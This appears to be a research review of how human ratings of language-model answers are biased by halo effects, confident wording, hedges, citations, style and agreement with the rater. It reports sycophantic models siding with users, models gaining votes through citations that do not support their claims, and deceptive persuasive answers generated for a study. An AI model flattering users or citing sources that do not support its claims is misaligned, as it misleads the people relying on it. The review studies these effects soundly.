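A high correlation between two ratings does not prove that there is a halo effect. A simple model shows why. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true quality T, a general impression G and a random error e:

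correctness rating = T(correct) + hG + e₁

helpfulness rating = T(helpful) + hG + e₂

The number h is the strength of the halo effect. If the impression is unrelated to the true qualities and the random errors are unrelated to everything else, then

Cov(ratings) = Cov(T(correct), T(helpful)) + h² Var(G).

Cov (covariance) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and Var (variance) measures how much one quantity varies. The ratings give only the total on the left. To separate the two terms on the right, a researcher needs either an independent measure of the true qualities or a way to change the general impression without changing those qualities.

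Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, took the first approach with 12 language models that graded student essays. He estimated the score each essay should receive, allowing for how strict each model was, and looked for correlations in the differences between the estimated and actual scores. His first comparison suggested that the models had at least as strong a halo effect as trained human graders, but the difference disappeared when he compared models and people on the same grading task. Having a model score each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect. People may benefit less from separate questions because they can remember their earlier opinions.

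### A worked example for honesty

Campbell and Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod table in 1959 to compare several qualities, each measured by several methods. The numbers below are invented correlations across 100 imaginary models, with honesty and helpfulness each measured by human ratings and by an independent test. The honesty test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in neutral conditions. The helpfulness test measures how many people complete a task with the model's help. Brackets mark each measure's reliability, the correlation expected between two uses of the same measure.

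| Invented correlations | Honesty rating | Helpfulness rating | Honesty test | Helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty rating | (.85) | | | |
| Helpfulness rating | .78 | (.88) | | |
| Honesty test | .25 | .20 | (.80) | |
| Helpfulness test | .45 | .60 | .15 | (.82) |

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies three criteria from Campbell and Fiske to language models that play users with particular personalities. Here they mean:

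1. Honesty ratings should correlate with the honesty test. They do, at .25, which is unlikely to be chance with 100 models.
2. This correlation should exceed those between one quality's rating and the other's test. It does not, because honesty ratings correlate more with the helpfulness test (.45).
3. It should also exceed the correlation between different qualities measured by the same method. It falls far short of the .78 between the two ratings.

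The correlation would still be low if both measures were perfectly reliable. Dividing .25 by the square root of .85 × .80 gives an estimate of only about .30. A developer who relied on these honesty ratings would mostly be choosing helpful models. The helpfulness ratings correlate more strongly with the helpfulness test, at .60, which meets the second criterion but not the third.

Real measures often fail the third criterion too. In the main dataset of the personality study, 99% of 360 tests met the first criterion, 79% met the second and 71% met the third.

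A real table of this kind would also need many models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour. The average correlation was .09, and no individual correlation was statistically significant. With 25 models, even a correlation of .25 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.16 to .59.

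### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer

Nvidia has published several datasets in which people score separate qualities of a language model's answers. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 200 trained raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on each quality. Helpfulness had a correlation of .85 with correctness, .63 with coherence, and about .25 with both complexity and length.

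Correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, .8525), and adding the other three ratings raised this only to 73.0%. Either correctness was nearly all that mattered to these raters when they judged helpfulness, or they used the correctness and helpfulness scales in much the same way.

The scales also overlap by definition. Wang and colleagues define correctness as including "all pertinent facts without errors". An answer can therefore lose points for correctness for leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. If a user asks why Palau moved its capital, "The capital is now Ngerulmud" is true, but it omits the reason for the move, which makes it both incomplete and unhelpful.

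The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to .94 in the next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which used about 1,000 raters and at least three ratings per answer. The researchers suggest that factual accuracy mattered more to helpfulness because almost all the new answers were coherent (coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4). But two other changes could each have raised the correlation even if what people found helpful stayed the same. Averaging several ratings reduces random error, and correctness scores varied more than before (a standard deviation of 1.27, up from 0.99).

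Agreement between raters offers a rough way to look for a halo effect in these data. For both correctness and helpfulness, individual raters in *HelpSteer2* agreed at about .79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This was after the team and its contractor had removed about half of all ratings, some of them for disagreement. If that figure is treated as the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of three is

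3 × .79 / (1 + 2 × .79) ≈ .92.

If raters' errors on the correctness and helpfulness scales were unrelated, the average ratings could not correlate above about .92, even if both scales measured the same thing. The observed correlation is .94, so the errors were probably related, although the calculation is only approximate. Either a halo effect or a simple oversight would produce related errors. For example, a rater who doesn't notice that Koror is no longer Palau's capital will score "It's Koror" too high on both scales.

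Overall preferences follow the same pattern. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two answers separately and then say which they preferred and by how much. Their preferences correlated at .90 with the difference between the helpfulness scores.

These results seem to conflict with the low weight of factual errors in Hosking's experiment. One reason is that correctness in HelpSteer includes completeness. Another is that each HelpSteer rater scored both correctness and helpfulness, while Hosking's team compared ratings from different people. A halo effect within each rater would raise the HelpSteer correlations, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure that effect.

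### Studies from 2026

Researchers do not seem to have repeated Hosking's experiments with models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer studies have measured how closely people's ratings of different qualities are related.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find language models. Across 386 evaluations, its five scores, which include factual accuracy and deceptiveness, correlated with one another at .42 to .72. The paper concludes that the qualities are related but not redundant. However, each score combines two opposite questions about the same quality, and the correlations between these paired questions were only .65 to .79. Some pairs of different qualities were therefore about as closely related as two questions about the same quality. The scores also measure how reliable a model seems to people, so they cannot show whether its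 answers were true.

Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, ran a much larger study. In *The State of HUMAINE*, people talked to two unnamed models and compared them on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and ethics, then chose an overall winner. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in these five ratings, which the company interprets as a halo effect. In about 42% of the votes, almost every rating favoured the same model. But in about 17%, at least one rating favoured the model that the person rejected overall, so some people do judge the qualities separately.

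The company also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave strong answers but ranked in the bottom half for human preference. It concludes that a model can be more correct but less preferred. However, the strengths it lists for these answers are helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual errors.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 people rate conversations about films on 18 qualities. Ratings of accuracy clustered with ratings of usefulness, response quality and ease of use, and the researchers describe a strong halo effect. But they had no independent measure of these qualities, so the clustering may partly reflect real differences between good and bad conversations. The recommendations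 also came from people, and accuracy in this field usually means that a recommendation suits the user, not that a statement is true.

Scores for factual accuracy can differ from scores for other qualities when a rubric separates them clearly. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores the written reasoning of language models for factuality, faithfulness, coherence and usefulness. Factuality correlated at .35 to .61 with the other three, which correlated at .90 to .98 with one another. Some reasoning contained only well-grounded claims but was too repetitive to be useful, and some was coherent but relied on an invented fact. The results come from benchmark problems, so they do not show that ordinary raters would make the same distinction in chatbot answers.

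### Scores that come from a language model

Datasets scored by a language model are not evidence of halo effects in human raters. The best-known such dataset is *UltraFeedback* (2023), in which GPT-4 scored answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback contains 255,864 answers. A correlation between the dataset's honesty and helpfulness scores would show how GPT-4 grades answers.

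A widely used version of the data, on which developers have trained open chatbots such as Zephyr-7B, discards the four scores and records only which of two answers won. *Helpful or Safe?*, the reanalysis described earlier, reports that its safety scorer slightly favoured the losing answers. The scorer agreed with the recorded winners significantly less often than the 50% expected by chance (p = .033), though the difference was only about 24 of the 500 pairs.

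### Correct answers may simply be more helpful

Correctness and helpfulness should be correlated even if every rater judges them separately and accurately, because factual errors can make an answer less helpful. For example, a user who needs the capital of Palau for a legal document gets little help from the wrong answer "It's Koror". This probably explains much of the correlation in HelpSteer. It explains less well why raters found more self-contradictions in answers to the wrong prompt, or why they reported fewer factual errors in answers that sounded authoritative.

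Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one quality at a time and having fact-checkers confirm that the others stayed the same.

| Test | If correct answers are simply more helpful | If there is a halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the headings and spacing from a true answer | Helpfulness ratings fall, but correctness ratings do not | Both fall |
| Add a wrong date that does not matter to the user | Correctness ratings fall, but helpfulness ratings hardly change | A good impression hides some of the error, or the error lowers both ratings |
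| Compare one person's correctness rating with another's helpfulness rating | The correlation is about as high as between one person's two ratings, after allowing for differences between raters | The correlation is lower |

HelpSteer2 had several raters for each answer, so researchers with the individual ratings could make the last comparison without collecting new data. That comparison would not distinguish a halo effect from a missed error that raised both of a rater's scores. Changing the answers would be more informative, because the fact-checkers would know which errors the raters should have found.

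A language model may not be a good substitute for these fact-checkers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a language model's scores correlated at .58 with the average of three human raters for image generation, but at only .17 and .16 for two writing tasks. Those scores were not limited to factual accuracy, but they suggest a model's judgments need checking for each kind of task.

To test whether raters can separate honesty from helpfulness, researchers could show them the answer "It's Ngerulmud" with evidence that the model was either 99% or 40% sure of it. If honesty scores differed between the two cases but helpfulness scores did not, this would suggest that raters can separate the two qualities when they have the evidence.

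## How confident wording, hedging and length change ratings

Raters usually judge an answer from its text alone, so its wording, length and layout can influence how much they think the model knows. The studies in this section used answers from language models or from a fictitious AI system. They measured whether people thought an answer was right, relied on it or preferred it to another. None collected honesty ratings, so any conclusion about those is an inference.

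### How sure models are, and how sure people are of them

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The paper first appeared as a preprint, then in a journal in 2025.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. For the exam questions, the researchers took the probabilities that each model assigned to the letters A to D, scaled them to add up to 1, and used the highest as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence.

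The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct, without seeing the model's own estimate. Few of them could have judged the answers to the exam questions without help. When they chose an answer themselves, they picked the model's 82% of the time, and when they picked a different one they were right only 33% of the time. Their estimates must therefore have depended largely on the explanation.

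This kind of estimate is similar to attributing knowledge to the model, but not the same, because a participant could think the model had probably guessed right without thinking it knew the answer.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

People's estimates can be too high or too low overall, and they can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the first fault with the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

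error = sum over groups of (n / N) × |average confidence − share correct|,

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. The calibration gap is the amount by which this error is larger for people's estimates than for the model's confidence.

They measured the second fault with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of .5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's AUC.

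Suppose a model answers 20 questions, and people find all the answers equally convincing.

| Invented example | Model's confidence | People's estimate | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy questions | 90% | 85% | 9 |
| 10 hard questions | 50% | 85% | 5 |

The model's calibration error is 0. People's is .15, because they gave 85% to answers that were right 70% of the time, so the calibration gap is .15. The 14 right and 6 wrong answers form 84 pairs. The model was more confident in the right answer in 45 pairs, equally confident in 34 and less confident in 5. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (45 + 17) / 84, or about .74. People's AUC is .50, so the discrimination gap is .24. If people lowered every estimate to 70%, they would close the calibration gap, but their estimates still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

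The results below include a third column for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | Model's confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | .141 | .165 | .111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | .751 | .589 | .694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | .746 | .602 | .652 |
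| AUC, GPT-4o | .781 | .593 | .689 |

For all three models, people given default explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was much less consistent across models, and was only .024 for GPT-4o.

The choice of questions also made people look more overconfident than they might be in ordinary use. To cover all levels of confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those that participants saw. Someone who gave every answer an 80% chance of being correct would have been badly overconfident in the experiment but slightly too cautious on the 5,000 questions. This does not explain the discrimination gap, because the model's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the same questions that participants saw.

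### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each came in a long version, a short version, or a version of about nine words that gave only the phrase and the answer. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34.

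Less confident wording lowered people's estimates for all three models. Longer explanations raised them, making the models seem more knowledgeable, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was .54 for long explanations and .57 for the nine-word versions, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence. They kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, the matching phrase was "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both gaps were smaller in this subset.

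The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was .203 and the AUC .649, both still better than with default explanations. The prompts also changed more than the opening phrase, because they asked the model to explain why it was unsure. One of the resulting explanations proposed answer A but ended by declaring D correct, and that contradiction was a better reason to distrust it than its hedge.

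Matched wording did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. A rater without a reference source would be in the same position.

### Reliance on plain and hedged statements

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, including Palau's. Participants saw the question and the beginning of a reply from an AI system called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". They could rely on Marvin or say that they would look up the answer later. Some replies had a weakener (the researchers' term for a hedge), some had a strengthener (an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's"), and the rest had neither.

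The 25 participants relied on nearly 90% of the strengthened replies, nearly 90% of the plain ones and about 10% of the hedged ones. People treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, even if the model's developer never intended it as one. A model that is 40% sure and answers "It's Ngerulmud" would probably win about as much trust as one that says it is certain.

Participants in this test could not see Marvin's answers, so they had only the wording to guide them. People who can also judge the content probably rely less on the wording.

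In further tests, new groups of 25 saw whole answers and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's right answers always had strengtheners and its wrong ones always had hedges, people learned within about 20 questions to rely on 99% of answers with strengtheners and 1% of those with hedges. Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners among the first 20 questions. In later rounds, where the wording was reliable again, this group scored 86%, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five right answers with hedges. These averages are slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying. But people can learn how far to trust a particular model's hedged answers if someone tells them when it was wrong. Raters who compare two unnamed models seldom get this feedback.

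All these tests were in English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same kind of overreliance in other languages.

### A penalty for doubt, but no bonus for certainty

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capitals, using the same kinds of replies. The average score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the usual formula for reward models, these averages imply that a plain reply would beat a strengthened one 96% of the time and a hedged one more than 99% of the time, while a strengthened reply would beat a hedged one 94% of the time.

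The preference data behind this reward model show a much weaker pattern.

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these shares imply that raters chose about 48% of the texts with a strengthener and 47% of those with a hedge. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

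Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not biased towards strong certainty. The data clearly show no preference for phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". The evidence of a bias against hedges is weaker, because the differences are small and the texts with hedges may have been worse in other ways. Judging by its name, one of the four datasets was also synthetic. The reward model's much larger penalty for hedges may be partly due to the odd replies in the test, which consisted of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Later tests of reward models have used more natural answers.

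This can be true even though more assertive answers received higher quality ratings in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, because an answer can be assertive without a strengthener. "It's Ngerulmud" already sounds more assertive than "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not sure", and adding "I'm 100% certain" may not improve it further. If raters mark down hedges and treat the other two forms about equally, hedged answers will be rated low on both assertiveness and quality, so the two ratings will be correlated. Researchers could test this explanation by writing the same answer in all three forms and asking separate groups to rate its assertiveness and its quality.

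### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A hedge helps people only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 pieces that the person cannot see. The researchers showed recordings of the games to 210 people in the United Kingdom. For each choice, participants estimated how likely GPT-4.1 was to have picked the right piece, rated how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the choice or do something about it. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

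Each participant saw one of five versions of the recordings.

| Version | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Apparent confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong choices only | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |
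| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 83.3 |

People who read the original messages could not tell right choices from wrong ones. A precise description of the piece reduced acceptance of errors by 21 percentage points but did not change how confident the system seemed. This suggests that when people have something to check, they can rate whether a choice is right separately from how sure the system sounds.

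The researchers used the answer key to place the hedges in the third version. They hedged 36 wrong choices, about half of the total, and no right ones. Acceptance of errors fell to 36%, close to the figure for people who could see the board. No real system could hedge this well, because it would have to know which of its choices were wrong.

A real system could use the method in the fourth version. The researchers asked the model for the probability that each piece was the intended one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread widely over several pieces. In this experiment, the model's uncertainty predicted its errors no better than chance (an AUC of .5). The method hedged 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones. Because nearly two-thirds of all choices were wrong, placing the 42 hedges at random would have hedged about 27 wrong choices.

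Acceptance of the 13 right choices that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for this drop, and the fall in acceptance across all right choices, compared with the description alone, was not statistically significant. The evidence that badly placed hedges do harm is therefore only suggestive. The evidence that they help less than well-placed hedges is firmer, because people who saw them were significantly worse at separating right choices from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges. The system sounded about equally unsure to both groups, so they could not tell from its tone whether its hedges deserved attention.

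### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations can also make an answer look well founded. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two unnamed chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In their analysis of the votes, the number of irrelevant citations predicted a win almost as strongly as the number of supporting citations (coefficients of .27 and .29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

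Miroyan and colleagues infer that the mere presence of citations may influence voters, but they stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer that makes more claims will often have more citations of both kinds, and voters may have liked its detail. Voters also could not always spot an irrelevant citation without opening the page and reading it closely, because some pages covered a related topic and some claims departed only slightly from the source. Whatever the reason, a model could gain votes by citing pages that do not support what it says. This matters more for an honesty rating than an ordinary mistake would, because a citation is also a statement about where a claim came from.

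In a smaller test, the researchers hid the citations. People compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in an ordinary chatbot arena, and had no clear preference across 544 votes. But they preferred the version with search when the question asked for a fact. Something other than the citations must have caused that preference, perhaps accuracy or just more specific detail.

Longer answers also tended to win in Search Arena, with a coefficient of .334. The coefficient was .156 on questions that asked for a fact, so voters favoured length less where a short answer would do.

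### Separating style from substance in public rankings

Public arenas turn votes like these into rankings of models. Some now publish a second ranking with style control, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a detailed version to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Their model is

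P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)).

Each β is the strength of a language model after allowing for style. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each γ shows how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

In a statistical model that included all the features, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%, and greater length by 8.3%. With an 11% rise in the odds, the bolder answer would win 52.6% of otherwise even contests. These advantages are small, but they add up because a language model tends to write in the same style in every answer. After full style control, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On the arena's website in July 2026, which uses a simpler adjustment, switching on style control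 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

The adjusted ranking may not be a better measure of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 models in both, the rank correlation was .717 before adjustment, .703 after adjusting for formatting and .635 after the full adjustment. They found no clear improvement on six more specialized tests either, though some of these covered only about ten models.

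One explanation is that style is partly a sign of quality. A capable model may organize its answers better, and a longer answer may be more complete. The results for length fit this idea. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation more length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, but among longer ones by only 6.3%, perhaps because voters wanted a full answer but cared less about length beyond that. Bold text, however, went with 15.8% higher odds of winning in single exchanges and only 3.1% higher odds in longer conversations. Voters may have looked past it once they had read more, but the two groups may also differ because people choose which conversations to continue. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the style of an answer and keep its content fixed.

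Statistical control may also fail to remove all of style's influence on ratings. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models with 795 votes, the typical length of a model's answers correlated with its rating at .78 before style control and .72 after. Studies also disagree about which features matter most. Lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length in *RSI Arena*, while *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, found that length mattered more than formatting.

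### When raters are right to mark down a hedge

Raters are sometimes right to give a hedged answer a lower rating, because some hedges make an answer less useful. If a model adds "I'm not sure, but" to every answer, the phrase gives readers no information about any particular answer and wastes their time. The automatic hedges in the puzzle experiment were nearly as uninformative.

Hedges can also be a sign of error. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. Guessing would have scored 25%. A rater who could not look anything up would therefore have been right to treat a hedge as evidence against an answer. This justifies a low score for correctness but not for honesty, since a hedge from an unsure model is honest.

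Even raters who know the facts and want models to be well calibrated would often choose the unhedged answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on questions like "What is the capital of Palau?" It can state its answers flatly, as if it were 100% sure, or add that it is 70% sure. The Brier score is a standard penalty for badly judged confidence. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

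| | Flat answer | Answer with "70% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if right | 0 | .09 |
| Penalty if wrong | 1 | .49 |
| Average penalty | .30 | .21 |

The hedge reduces the average penalty, so the model should use it. But a rater who applies the Brier score to one answer at a time will prefer the flat version whenever the answer is right, which is 70% of the time. The hedged version wins the other 30% by a much larger margin, but a choice between two answers does not record the margin. A reward model that fitted these choices, and could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, would give the flat version the higher score. The ratings would favour the model that hedges only if raters said how much better one answer was and counted a confident error as much worse than an unnecessary hedge.

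## How agreement with the rater changes ratings

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Agreement is not always sycophantic. A model should agree with a user who correctly says that the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud. But raters may score an answer highly because it fits their beliefs or feelings, whether or not it is accurate and candid.

The studies in this section used answers from language models. None collected a separate honesty rating, although one included truthfulness in a broader trust scale. Most conclusions about honesty ratings are therefore inferences.

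### Three reasons to prefer agreement

Suppose a user asks a model to check her travel article, which names Koror as Palau's capital. The reply "The capital is Ngerulmud, not Koror" is true but unwelcome. She might rate it poorly for any of three reasons.

She may take agreement as evidence of truth. Suppose she gives Koror an 80% chance of being the capital and Ngerulmud 20%. She also thinks the model is equally likely to be an expert that is right 90% of the time or a guesser that is right half the time. She would expect an expert to name Koror with probability

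0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and a guesser to name it with probability 0.5. If the model says Koror, the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it says Ngerulmud, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. Her reasoning is sound and she has no wish for flattery, but because she started from a mistake, she attributes more knowledge to a model that repeats it.

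She may also enjoy being agreed with. Or she may accept the correction but think the model should have been gentler, perhaps by praising the article first.

| Why the rater prefers agreement | Correctness rating of the true answer | Overall rating | What should remove the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it as evidence of truth | Low | Low | Looking up the capital |
| Enjoys it | High, unless a halo effect lowers it | Low | Having someone else rate the answer |
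| Thinks the model should be gentle | High | Low | Wording the correction more gently |

The overall rating is low in every row, so readers can't tell the rater's reason from it. An honesty rating might be low in the first row if the rater treats a false statement as a dishonest one. It should stay high in the last row, because finding an answer too blunt is no reason to think it insincere.

### Agreement in preference data

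Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic had collected to train its models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how strongly each feature predicted people's choices when the others stayed the same, using the kind of formula that Zilinskas and colleagues later applied to style. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

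Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to choose an answer if it was truthful. Even the most important features, taken individually, changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points.

The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so an answer could count as agreeing because it did what the user asked, such as giving a vegetarian recipe. Sharma and colleagues also combined two features, agreement with the user's stated views and with implied ones, and ranked the combination against single features, which gave agreement an advantage.

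Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They used a language model to label users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly agrees). They compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

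| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

The two answers in a pair were often equally agreeable. In the other pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. When a factual claim is true, the answer that agrees with it will usually be correct, so people may choose that answer for its accuracy.

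Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters generally reward flattery. This conclusion is fair for Anthropic's data and for Community Alignment, which was designed to capture the values of people in five countries. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because people there favoured the agreeable answer more when a user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid.

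Chatbot Arena voters judge replies in their own conversations, which gives them more opportunity to enjoy agreement. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and raters, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of judging one's own conversations. Higher stakes were associated with a stronger preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena but a weaker one in Anthropic's data.

### Convincing answers to people with mistaken beliefs

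Sharma and colleagues also tested how often people prefer a convincing false answer to a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated each to be true. In response to a user's request for comment on each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph defending the belief and another explaining why it was wrong. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each defence and used a reward model to select the best.

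Five people then chose between the two paragraphs for each misconception, making 1,330 judgments in all. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. In the text, Sharma and colleagues give exact percentages only for the Claude 2 reward model. It scored the false defence above the correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It also scored the defence above a bare reply such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, but the defence had the advantage of being a detailed paragraph rather than a single sentence.

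The raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had little reason to feel flattered. The paragraph defending the belief did not need to flatter anyone either, since the language model was instructed to deceive people with subtle and persuasive arguments. Because the raters were not allowed to look anything up, the experiment mostly measured whether they could recognize a bad argument on an unfamiliar subject. Some raters may have shared a misconception and taken agreement with it as evidence that the paragraph was correct.

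A few of the hardest items were also debatable, such as the claim that human diets have become worse because of processed and junk food. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true, and choosing a response that defends a true claim would not be an error.

### Advice about personal conflicts

People have more to gain from agreement when the subject is their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions or self-image instead of a factual claim. They first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the writer of each post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

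In their first experiment with people, 804 participants imagined having written one of four such posts. Each read either a GPT-4o reply that took the writer's side or a rewritten reply that followed the community's verdict. In the second, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

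| Rating | Increase with the agreeing AI, imagined conflict | Increase with the agreeing AI, own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in its ability and reliability | 6% | 8% |
| Moral trust | 6% | 9% |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% | 13% |

All the differences were statistically significant. Participants who were given the agreeing AI were also more convinced that they had been right, by about 2 points out of 7 for the imagined conflicts and 1 point for their own. They were less willing to apologize or make amends.

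The moral trust score is the closest of these measures to an honesty rating. It averages six items, including whether the AI is truthful, genuine and considerate, so a rise could mean that agreement made the AI seem more honest or only kinder. Participants' written comments suggest that they did not see the agreement as a sign of bias. They mentioned objectivity about equally often for both versions, and some described the agreeing AI as giving an "honest assessment".

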